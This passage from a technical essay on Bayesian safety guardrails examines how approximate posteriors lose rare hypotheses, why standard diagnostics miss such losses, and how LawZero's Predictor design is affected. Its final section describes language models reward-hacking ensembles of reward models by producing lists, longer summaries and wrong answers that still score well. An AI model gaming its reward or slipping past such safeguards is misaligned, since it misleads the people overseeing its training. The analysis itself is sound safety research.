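If two inputs are mirror images of each other across the origin, the output variance anywhere on the line between them is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The hidden units are independent, so the output variance is the sum of their separate contributions, plus that of a constant. A unit contributes more when the signal entering it has a higher mean or a wider spread. Between the two inputs, the spread is never wider than at the ends, and the mean is never higher than the larger of its values there. Each unit therefore contributes no more between the inputs than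 it does at one of them.

If the network is confident near both clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its standard deviation in the gap can be at most about 0.14. By Chebyshev's inequality, it can give at most 2% probability to functions that differ from its average prediction by 1 or more at a given point in the gap. The exact posterior might give them half its probability, because there are no data in the gap to contradict them.

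Foong and colleagues also proved that mean-field networks with more hidden layers can match any continuous pattern of means and variances if they are wide enough. But in their experiments, variational inference in deeper networks still tended to underestimate uncertainty in the gap.

Greater width can cause the opposite failure. Beau Coker and colleagues (2022) studied mean-field networks with Gaussian noise and odd activation functions, such as tanh, which change sign when their input does. They proved that as the width grows, the predictions of the best approximation converge to those of the prior, as if there were no data. Fitting the data better can improve the objective by only a limited amount, which limits the best approximation's KL divergence from the prior. In a very wide network, changing the distribution over weights within that limit barely changes the function.

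A guardrail built on such an approximation would not lose support, because the functions would keep roughly their prior probabilities. It would also never rule any of them out, so it would stay as cautious as it was before it received any data. Coker and colleagues found that the result need not hold for non-odd activations, and that their bounds were too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size.

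### Sampling the weights

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves, on image and text classifiers. Using the full data set at every step took hundreds of specialised processors, even for networks small by the standards of the time. The samples gave more accurate predictions than ordinary training or an ensemble of separately trained networks. The chains also mixed much better in their predictions than in individual weights, which makes sense because many weight settings give the same function.

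The same networks did surprisingly badly when the test images differed from the training images, for example because of added noise. A follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues traced this to weights that the training data had not constrained. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the fit, so they keep their prior distribution. When that pixel is not black in a test image, these weights add random amounts to the output. The posterior kept a wide range of functions, as a safety proof would need, but most of them predicted nonsense on images unlike the training images.

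Samplers have since become faster. Emanuel Sommer and colleagues (2025) trained several networks from different starting points, then ran a sampler called microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo from each trained network. They reported that this method was up to ten times faster than an established sampler and predicted at least as well. This makes sampling practical for more problems, but on networks far smaller than current language models. Like other parallel chains, the method may also never reach a region of functions far from all the starting points.

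### Networks that learn to infer

Samuel Müller and colleagues (2022) avoided inference over weights with the prior-fitted network, a form of amortised inference. The network trains on data sets simulated from the prior, learning to predict outputs withheld from each data set instead of the hypothesis that generated it. It then takes a real data set as input and makes predictions in a single pass. The training loss is lowest when the network averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Müller and colleagues found that these networks could imitate Gaussian processes almost perfectly and run hundreds of times faster than other methods.

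A very rare hypothesis may never appear in the simulations, and even if it appears, the loss may barely penalize the network for ignoring it. Suppose a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million predicts a fixed sequence of 100 bits, and all the others predict fair coin tosses. On that sequence, an exact Bayesian loses about 20 bits before the hypothesis dominates the posterior, while a network that ignores the hypothesis loses 100. The extra 80 bits occur once in a million data sets, so ignoring the hypothesis adds only 0.00008 bits to the average loss.

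A guardrail based on the worst credible hypothesis is also hard to implement, because the network outputs only a prediction averaged over hypotheses, and this average doesn't reveal which hypotheses are still credible.

### Training on few tasks

A network's support can also extend beyond its training tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task had its own hidden coefficients, and each output was the sum of a list of numbers multiplied by those coefficients, plus noise. The transformer saw a sequence of examples from one task and had to predict the next output. The experimenters varied the number of training tasks but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

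When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched an exact Bayesian whose prior contained only those tasks. It did as well as possible on them but could not solve new ones. With many more tasks, it began to solve new ones, and its predictions approached those of a Bayesian whose prior covered every possible set of coefficients. In a smaller transformer, this change came at about 2,900 tasks, and training four times as long left the threshold roughly the same.

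Exact inference on the training distribution would have given the new tasks probability zero. The transformer could solve them only because it departed from exact inference, so approximation added support in this case.

A safety proof could not easily use the extra support, because the training distribution determines the prior in the proof, whereas the extra tasks depend on the network and how it learns. The new tasks also came from the same simple family as the old ones, so success on them is weak evidence about a hypothesis of a different kind. Longer training may also remove the extra support. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) modelled transformers as shifting between a general strategy and one that memorises the training tasks. Over training, their models could move from the general strategy to the memorising one, and they took longer to do so when there were more tasks.

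### LawZero's Predictor

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, wants to train a network to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design and argue that it would be safe. The hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. They assume that the prior gives every causal model a positive probability (full support) and that at least one of the models is correct (realizability). In support of realizability, they point out that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

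Nobody can compute this posterior, so a network called the Predictor estimates it. The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore never gives an answer zero probability, but it may still have dropped some hypotheses. For example, a 0.1% probability of harm could come entirely from hypotheses that leave out the real danger.

Before training, a separate process labels each record as a fact or a claim that someone made. If an inspector reports that a leak did no harm, the data establish only that the inspector said so, not that it is true. This helps separate the two hypotheses from the earlier example, that harm has *occurred* and that it has been *recorded*. The protection depends on correct labels, because the design treats anything labelled as a fact as true. If an instrument's reading is labelled as a fact about the world, someone who tampers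 with the instrument can introduce falsehoods that the design treats as true.

### What the Explainer has to propose

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use a second model called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements, which are unobserved statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how probable each one is and how probable the answer would be if it were true or false. For a question X and a latent statement with possible values z, the law of total probability gives

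P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

With exact probabilities, every choice of latent statement would give the same answer. The choice matters because the Predictor's direct answers can be wrong. In the earlier example, only one hypothesis predicted harm, its posterior was 1%, and the average probability of harm was 0.9%. If the Predictor misses that hypothesis, its direct answer may be zero. If the Explainer then proposes the hypothesis as a latent statement, the Predictor may correctly assign it a probability of 1% and assign harm a probability of 90% if it is true, which gives 0.9% again. If the Explainer proposes only a statement about tomorrow's weather, the Predictor still assigns harm a probability of zero whether or not the statement is true, so the average is also zero.

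Proposing the right statement may not be enough, because the design draws truth values at random from the Predictor's probabilities. With 20 draws, a statement with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of being drawn as false every time, which would make the average zero again.

When a question involves someone's claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer's latent statements to include whether that claim is true. This is their only explicit requirement on what the Explainer must propose. It covers dangers that people have mentioned in the relevant records, but the Explainer doesn't have to propose every latent statement above some posterior probability. A separate condition, semantic coverage, forbids the Predictor from confidently excluding the intended meaning of a question, but a Predictor could interpret the question correctly and still overlook the hypothesis that matters.

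The accuracy argument instead assumes that the complete system, including any averaging over latent statements, converges to the posterior. This means that as training continues, the error shrinks towards zero on all but a vanishing share of the questions the system receives in use. If this holds, the Explainer must have proposed good enough statements for nearly all of those questions, but the assumption does not explain how it would find them. The training objective's only minimum is the exact posterior, so the Predictor has the right target, but this does not show that training will reach it.

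Even when the assumption holds, the Predictor can make errors that matter for safety. For a chosen ρ, the guarantee limits how often the Predictor gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives more than ρ. If ρ is 1% and the posterior gives harm a probability of 0.9%, the Predictor can give it zero without this counting as a failure. With a smaller ρ, it would count as a failure, but the guarantee would require more training. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. If one question in 100,000 is of this kind, a system that answers a million questions a day will meet about 10 of them daily.

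### Safety relative to the posterior

The guardrail in this design blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Small probabilities therefore matter more than they would in a simple average. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.01% if the system withholds the answer. Releasing it leaves the chance at 0.01% under most hypotheses, but raises it to 90% under one with a posterior probability of 0.1%. The overall chance is then about 0.1%, ten times higher, and the log-odds rise by 2.3. With a threshold of 1, a guardrail using the exact posterior would block the answer, but one using a Predictor that had dropped that hypothesis would release it.

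The design also raises any probability below a small limit to that limit, to avoid infinite log-odds. If the limit were 1%, both numbers in this example would become 1%, and the guardrail would release the answer even with the exact posterior.

The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose deployment behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set level. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every training step, the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C · R.

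The theorem measures harm using the exact posterior, so a Predictor that ignores a hazard may still count as safe if the data are too scarce for the posterior to reflect that hazard. The 2025 harm bound, by contrast, concerned the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues say they do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and they set aside harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. They address the risk of a Predictor making many coordinated errors, as if it were pursuing a goal. They aim to keep C small by never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

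To show why R should be small, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

Support loss is a reason to doubt that the errors would be nearly independent. Suppose all 10,000 judgements depend on one hypothesis, such as that a certain style of reassurance leaves vulnerable people worse off. A Predictor that has dropped this hypothesis makes all the errors at once, without having any goal. If 1% of the Predictors in some band have dropped it, R is at least 1%.

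In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely change the loss and many Predictors in the band share them. Dropping a rare hypothesis can change the loss that little. In the log-odds example, lowering the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only 0.0014 nats to the expected log loss on that question. The design reserves a minimum share of training for questions about harm, but if that share is 1%, the effect on the total loss is a hundred times smaller. How many Predictors would share such an omission is an open empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues leave bounds on R for specific threats to future work.

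### How coherent are language models?

LawZero's paper does not report results from a trained Predictor, but researchers have tested whether ordinary language models behave like approximate Bayesians. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how much a model changed its probabilities after new evidence with the change its own likelihoods implied. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker likes social observers.

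Across five families of models without fine-tuning, the correlation between actual and expected changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion parameters. The actual changes were too small in every model. For the Qwen model, the slope of actual against expected changes was 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1.

A Bayesian would show a slope of about one half after tempering the likelihood with T = 2, which delays the loss of hypotheses. But tempering cannot explain why about a quarter of the Qwen model's changes went in the wrong direction. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also lower the slope, so the models may learn faster than the slope suggests. Imran and colleagues caution against extending the result to larger or fine-tuned models.

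Filbry and colleagues looked for contradictions that would let someone bet against a model and win whatever happened. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes when exactly one must occur. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model failed more than half of the tests of each kind. When they asked them in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B failed one in 30. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the separate conversations are the closer comparison.

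*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the identity the Explainer relies on. Each model read a short set of records and then answered questions in separate calls. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a gazette, is careful. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is not. Together these give a 0.307 probability of closure, which should match the model's direct answer about the plant.

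The residual is the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the one assembled from the parts. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent contradictions from random variation between wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
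|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The two residual columns use different averages and partly different questions, so a persistent residual can exceed the mean. The two best models were within about two percentage points of coherence on average. Nearly all the models were almost perfectly coherent when the records stated every probability and the calculation was simple. They did worst when the records used words such as "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims. In those cases, Haiku's mean residual was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64.

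Asking again would average out the variation between wordings, but not the persistent contradictions. The contradictions mostly differed from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove them either. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, more reasoning did not make a model more coherent.

For every model, the answer assembled from its parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of the cases. This shows that averaging over latent statements can add errors when the model misjudges the parts. The Explainer would not necessarily fail, because LawZero would train its Predictor to make the two answers agree, which these models' developers did not do.

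When asked what would happen if someone imposed a certain way of charging batteries, DeepSeek and GLM also each once mistakenly gave the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge that way. DeepSeek answered 0.67 when the correct figure was 0.61, although it got every part of the calculation right. This mistake would matter for LawZero's guardrail, which has to estimate what releasing an answer would cause.

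The test provides little evidence about rare hypotheses, because Potash kept only items in which the probabilities of the answer and the latent statement were between 10% and 90%. He also supplied the latent statements, so the models did not have to generate them. A model that has dropped a hypothesis can pass such a test perfectly. If it gives the hypothesis zero probability and predicts no harm if the hypothesis is false, its direct answer and its assembled answer are both zero, so they agree.

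## Can a lost hypothesis be detected?

Statisticians routinely check the accuracy of approximate posteriors, but most of their checks cover only hypotheses that the method has already found. An approximation can therefore pass these checks even if it has lost the hypothesis that matters.

### Chains that agree with each other

The most widely used check on Markov chain samplers is a number called R-hat. A statistician runs several chains from different starting points and follows some quantity, such as one parameter. If W is the average variance of that quantity within a chain, and V is the variance of the chains' averages, then for long chains

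R-hat ≈ √(1 + V / W)

When all the chains sample the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01. They split each chain in half so that drift within a chain also raises R-hat. They also replace the values with ranks, and they repeat the calculation for distances from the median because the older formula missed a chain with only a third of the others' variance.

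The second standard check is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as well as the chains' correlated draws do. With N draws from each of M chains, it is NM / (1 + 2Σρₜ), where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. A chain that moves slowly has highly correlated draws, and therefore a small effective sample size. Vehtari and colleagues require an effective sample size of at least 400 across all chains.

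Both checks can fail on the earlier posterior with 90% of its probability near θ = 0 and 10% near θ = 20, where an action causes harm if θ is above 10. Suppose each of four chains produces 1,000 nearly independent draws from the mode where it starts:

| Starting points | R-hat | Effective sample size | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four near 0 | 1.00 | About 4,000 | 0 |
| Three near 0, one near 20 | 1.5 | Close to 2 | 0.25 |

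In the first row, both checks pass although the exact probability of harm is 0.1. If each starting point has a 90% chance of leading to the larger mode, this happens in 66% of runs. In the second row, a single chain in the smaller mode is enough to trigger a warning. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck in different modes, the effective sample size falls to about the number of modes found.

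Computing R-hat for the harmful event itself doesn't help, because in the first row every draw puts θ below 10, so V and W are both zero and R-hat is undefined. Vehtari and colleagues say their improved R-hat "can be defeated too". An effective sample size of 400 is also too small for rare hypotheses, since 400 independent draws would miss a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.1% two times out of three.

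### The shape of the importance weights

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a statistic called k-hat for checking a variational approximation q. They draw hypotheses from q and divide each one's prior times its likelihood by its probability under q. If q were exact, the ratios would all be equal. If q gives too little probability to the tails of the posterior, a few ratios are enormous. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest ratios, and k-hat is its estimated shape parameter. They consider q close to the posterior if k-hat is below 0.5, usable up to 0.7 and unreliable above that.

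In a cancer-classification problem with 7,129 features and 72 observations, k-hat was 9.8, and the approximation had missed a mode of one parameter. Yao and colleagues expect that a mode missing from one parameter will usually distort the joint distribution enough for k-hat to detect it.

But k-hat cannot detect the loss of an isolated mode. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the posterior has two separate modes with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and q is a Gaussian that matches one of them. The posterior density divided by q is then constant wherever q has draws, at 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the mode, so k is zero, as it would be for a perfect fit. An approximation could therefore lose 80% of the posterior and still pass. Yao and colleagues suggest fitting q from several widely spread starting points, which can work. They also suggest estimating the forward KL divergence by reweighting the draws,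 but this cannot reveal a mode that the draws never reach unless someone already knows P(D).

Even when q misses no modes, k-hat is a poor guide to accuracy. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) describes an approximation with a k-hat of 0.40 that was less accurate than one with 0.55, and concludes that k-hat measures whether reweighting will work rather than how accurate q is. In the regression simulations of *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), k-hat had no clear relationship with relative prediction error.

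*A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) proposes running short Markov chains from draws of q. If the chains move to a different distribution, the size of the shift gives a lower bound on q's error. In the two-mode example, chains started from N(0, 1) would almost certainly stay near 0, so the lower bound would be about zero. That bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

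### Simulating data from a known truth

Simulation-based calibration tests a method on data for which the tester knows the true hypothesis. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the approximate method on these data and take M independent draws from the result.
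3. Choose a test quantity and count how many draws have a lower value than the hypothesis from the first step, breaking ties at random.

After many repetitions, every count from 0 to M should be about equally common if the inference is exact.

This procedure can catch a missing mode. Among simulated data sets that lead to the two-mode posterior, the true θ is near 20 in 10% of cases. If the method always returns N(0, 1), the true θ exceeds all M draws in those cases, so the highest count occurs far too often.

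The result depends on which quantities are tested. If testers check only the parameters, a method that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass. Modrák and colleagues prove that quantities that also depend on the data, such as the likelihood, can in principle reveal any mismatch. The procedure usually takes hundreds of runs, which takes a lot of computation with a Markov chain sampler but, as *BayesFlow 2* (2026) points out, is routine for a trained amortised network.

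Averaging over simulations can hide errors. Yao and colleagues used a variant that tests only for bias. In the cancer problem, it detected no bias in one coefficient, even though the approximation badly underestimated that coefficient for the real data. The approximation was mostly a spike at zero and the prior was symmetric, so positive and negative errors cancelled out across the simulations.

A lost hypothesis is harder to detect when it is rare. Suppose a method always drops a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, and the test quantity is 1 for that hypothesis and 0 for all others. With 99 draws per run, the highest count should occur in 1% of runs, and the loss raises this to 1.0001%. The excess would take about 90 billion runs to reach three standard deviations.

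*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to test whether inference works for the data actually observed. The tester draws the test hypotheses from the approximate posterior, q, instead of the prior, then simulates further data from them (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). This concentrates the test on relevant hypotheses but excludes any that q has dropped. In the two-mode example, all the test values would be near 0, so the method could pass.

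### Accuracy on held-out data

Another check is to hold out some data when fitting and measure the average log probability that the approximation assigns to them. This can reveal that a model fits the real world badly, which simulation-based calibration cannot do because it uses data simulated from the model.

However, a good held-out score does not show that q is close to the posterior. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, increasing the correlation between features made a mean-field approximation worse, but its score rose because prediction also became easier. The approximation even scored higher than the exact posterior, partly because the model was wrong. Held-out scores, like other measures based on averaged predictions, are also insensitive to rare hypotheses.

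### How hard is it to test convergence?

No efficient test can reliably detect convergence for every Markov chain, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved this for a deliberately forgiving version of the problem. The test receives:

- the rule that computes the chain's next state from its current state and some random bits
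- a starting state
- two times, t and t_max, with a promise that the chain mixes by t_max

The test has to distinguish between a chain whose total variation distance from its target is below 1/4 − δ by step t and one whose distance is still above 1/4 + δ at step ct, where c is at least 1. Either answer is acceptable in all other cases. The test may take any time polynomial in the size of the rule, t and t_max.

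When t_max is large enough compared with t, this is at least as hard as deciding whether two given sampling programs produce similar or very different distributions, which computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can do in general. If the chain has to converge from every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution. If there is no promised t_max and the times may be exponentially long, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

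The coNP proof uses a chain that can get stuck only at assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Suppose the formula has 100 true-or-false variables. The chain moves among all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, usually staying put half the time and otherwise flipping one variable at random. At an assignment that satisfies the formula, its chance of leaving is much smaller, for example one in a million at each step. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the chain mixes quickly from every start. If one does, a chain that starts there stays for about a million steps on average. A test that could tell these cases apart would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. Running more chains would rarely help, because a single satisfying assignment has only about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ of the target probability.

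These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a proof that a particular sampler mixes quickly, like the one Yang and colleagues gave for variable selection. They also don't rule out tests that catch many failures or exploit the structure of a particular problem. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that failure to mix can be easier to demonstrate than success. Someone who knows two starting states from which the chain behaves differently can convince a sceptic that it hasn't mixed by repeatedly identifying which state produced a sample.

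### Why past data cannot reveal some losses

Even with unlimited computing power, past predictions cannot reveal the loss of a hypothesis that agrees with a surviving one on all the data. Suppose h and h′ give every past observation the same probability. For an action nobody has tried, h predicts no harm and h′ predicts a 90% chance of harm. The exact posterior gives them 0.99 and 0.01, while the approximation gives them 1 and 0. The predicted probability of the past data is then

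0.99 · P(D | h) + 0.01 · P(D | h′) = P(D | h)

which is also the approximation's prediction. The same holds for held-out data on which the two hypotheses agree. Any test that uses only these predictions has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same result. But a guardrail with α = 0.001 would put the risk of the new action at 90% using the exact posterior and at zero using the approximation.

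More data of the same kind cannot separate Cohen and Hutter's cautious copy from the truth, or Bengio and colleagues' hypothesis that harm has *occurred* from their hypothesis that it has been *recorded*. Trying the action would separate the first pair, but the guardrail exists to prevent that. If the recorder fails, an approximation that kept only the "recorded" hypothesis will predict later records better than the exact posterior, so a designer who selected for accuracy would favour the approximation that had lost the true hypothesis.

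This argument does not cover every diagnostic. R-hat could reveal the loss of h′ if the designer monitored the predicted harm from the untried action and at least one chain had found h′. Simulation-based calibration could also reveal it, because the tester knows which hypothesis generated the data and can use the harm that hypothesis predicts as the test quantity. But the simulations would almost never include a hypothesis as rare as a cautious copy.

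### Testing with planted hypotheses

A designer can get around this rarity by choosing a dangerous hypothesis, making sure the prior includes it, and checking whether the method keeps it. This works with real data, even if no observation bears on the danger. Before the catastrophe, the data cannot change the ratio of a cautious copy's probability to its original's, so q should preserve the prior ratio. The designer can build a copy of any hypothesis in q and check this without computing the sum in Bayes' rule. If the prior ratio is one to a thousand but the ratio in q is one to a million, q has reduced the copy's relative weight a thousandfold.

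This test relies on examining the weights in q directly, so it is harder to apply to a network that outputs only averaged predictions. The designer also has to let the method find the planted hypothesis by itself, because adding it to the working list would test only whether the method retains it.

If a method keeps all of 300 randomly chosen planted hypotheses, the designer can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than 1% of hypotheses of that kind. Establishing the failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per decision from the earlier example would take about 300 million planted hypotheses. Even then, the result would apply only to hypotheses like the planted ones, and designers can plant only dangers they can describe.

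### Comparison with exact inference

On a small problem such as the exploding bandit, which has 1,024 possible reward vectors, a computer can calculate the exact posterior and find the smallest value of q(h) / P(h | D) over all hypotheses. This value is the largest c for which the multiplicative lower bound holds on those data. Modrák and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Marco Cusumano-Towner and Vikash Mansinghka for estimating the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between an approximation and a gold-standard posterior. Like forward KL alone, that sum can stay small when q gives a rare hypothesis far too little weight, so the smallest ratio is more informative for a guardrail.

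A method that loses hypotheses on small problems is a poor candidate for large ones. Success on small problems is weaker evidence, because mode collapse, particle loss and slow mixing can get much worse as problems grow. If c halved with each additional yes-or-no choice in a hypothesis, it would be about 0.001 with 10 choices and 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ with 300. Comparisons at several sizes could reveal such a trend, but relying on it for a large system would require an argument that it continues.

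### Searching for harmful explanations

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could imitate how people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong before a dangerous decision. Searching for hypotheses in this way can prove that q is wrong. When the search proposes a complete hypothesis, the designer can multiply that hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and compare the product with those of the hypotheses q has kept. If the new hypothesis scores higher than any one of them but has no weight in q, then q wrongly excludes it.

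The designer can also divide the new hypothesis's score by the total score of all known hypotheses, including the new one. Undiscovered hypotheses could only increase that total, so the result is an upper bound on the new hypothesis's posterior. If the designer uses this bound to decide whether to consider the hypothesis, any error will be toward considering it.

An unsuccessful search proves much less. As with the logical formula, it is easy to check a proposed solution but hard to show that none exists. We can test the search by planting hypotheses for it to find. If it finds 90 out of 100, it probably misses about a tenth of similar hypotheses. This estimate is less reliable for unfamiliar dangers, especially if the same model produced q and runs the search, because it may miss the same hypothesis both times.

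## Has support loss been seen to weaken a safety mechanism?

Researchers have used approximate posteriors to stop AI systems from exploiting mistakes in their reward functions, and some of these safeguards have failed. The approximation may have dropped a hypothesis that the safeguard needed, the prior may never have included that hypothesis, or the system may have kept it but given it too little influence on the decision.

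### Ensembles of reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. With enough training, the language model produces responses that score highly but people would dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

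One defence is to train several reward models and treat them as a rough sample from the posterior over reward functions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network but using different random seeds. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the true reward of every response. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the preferences to imitate human disagreement.

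They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score resembles the guardrail's reliance on the worst credible hypothesis, because it works as long as at least one of the five models does not overestimate the reward. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, the lowest-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

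Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. But they disagreed about responses selected to please one of them, especially if their pretraining seeds differed. On a summarization task, they picked the best of several candidates and measured how often a larger reward model preferred it to an ordinary summary:

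| Reward models used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Some reward hacks survived even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After the language model was trained against the ensemble, about half of its responses were lists. In the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. Every ensemble member scored the hacked responses as improvements.

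The lists look like a case of support loss. They were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a reward function unaffected by lists might fit the data about as well as one that scores them higher. A broad posterior would then include both kinds of function, but all five trained networks scored lists higher. However, nobody computed the exact posterior, and pretraining could have made a function unaffected by lists improbable from the start.

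The comparison between pretraining seeds is stronger evidence. Networks with different pretraining fitted the preferences equally well, but gave lower scores to responses that networks with shared pretraining overrated. The ensembles with shared pretraining had therefore left out reward functions that the data allowed. These reward functions were lost if the prior covers all settings of the weights, but the prior may never have included them if it covers only settings near one pretrained network.

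Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the remaining hacks to responses far from the training data. Ensembles tend to express uncertainty well when the choice between two responses is close, but they underestimate it for responses unlike any in training, where all the members can make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards such responses.

### Later ensembles and other Bayesian reward models

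More varied ensembles have not removed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems, with its solutions judged by itself and three models from other developers. The reward was the average of the four evaluators' log-probabilities of answering "Yes" to approve a solution. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This may not be support loss, because one evaluator may have scored the wrong solutions low while the others' high scores kept the average up.

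An earlier experiment shows how much the rule for combining an ensemble's scores can matter. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports significant overoptimization when a language model was trained on an ensemble's average score, and none once the reward included a penalty for disagreement among its members. The members must have disagreed about the bad responses for the penalty to work, and averaging their scores hid that disagreement.

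Even an exact posterior can encourage reward hacking if the system uses it badly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a standard way of treating control as Bayesian inference, in which the probability that a response is optimal is exp(r/β) for a reward r of at most zero. Averaging this over an uncertain reward gives the response an effective reward of

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

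which is at least as high as the average reward. Suppose β is 1 and a response has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. Its average reward is −5, but its effective reward is about −0.7, so the system would prefer it to a response with a certain reward of −1. The posterior gives the bad outcome its full 50%, and the decision rule almost ignores it.

Shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how fast averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. Its bound is useful when the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original model's responses. If the errors of five reward models are independent and equally large, averaging cuts their variance by 80%. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance by only 40%, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise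 the reduction above 50%.

Pairwise correlations between judges can't rule out joint failure, according to work cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Suppose three judges each wrongly approve half of a set of bad answers, and any two of them err independently. All three might approve the same quarter of the answers, or there might be no answer that all three approve. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases, but a rule that takes the lowest score would approve a quarter of the bad answers in the first case and none in the second.

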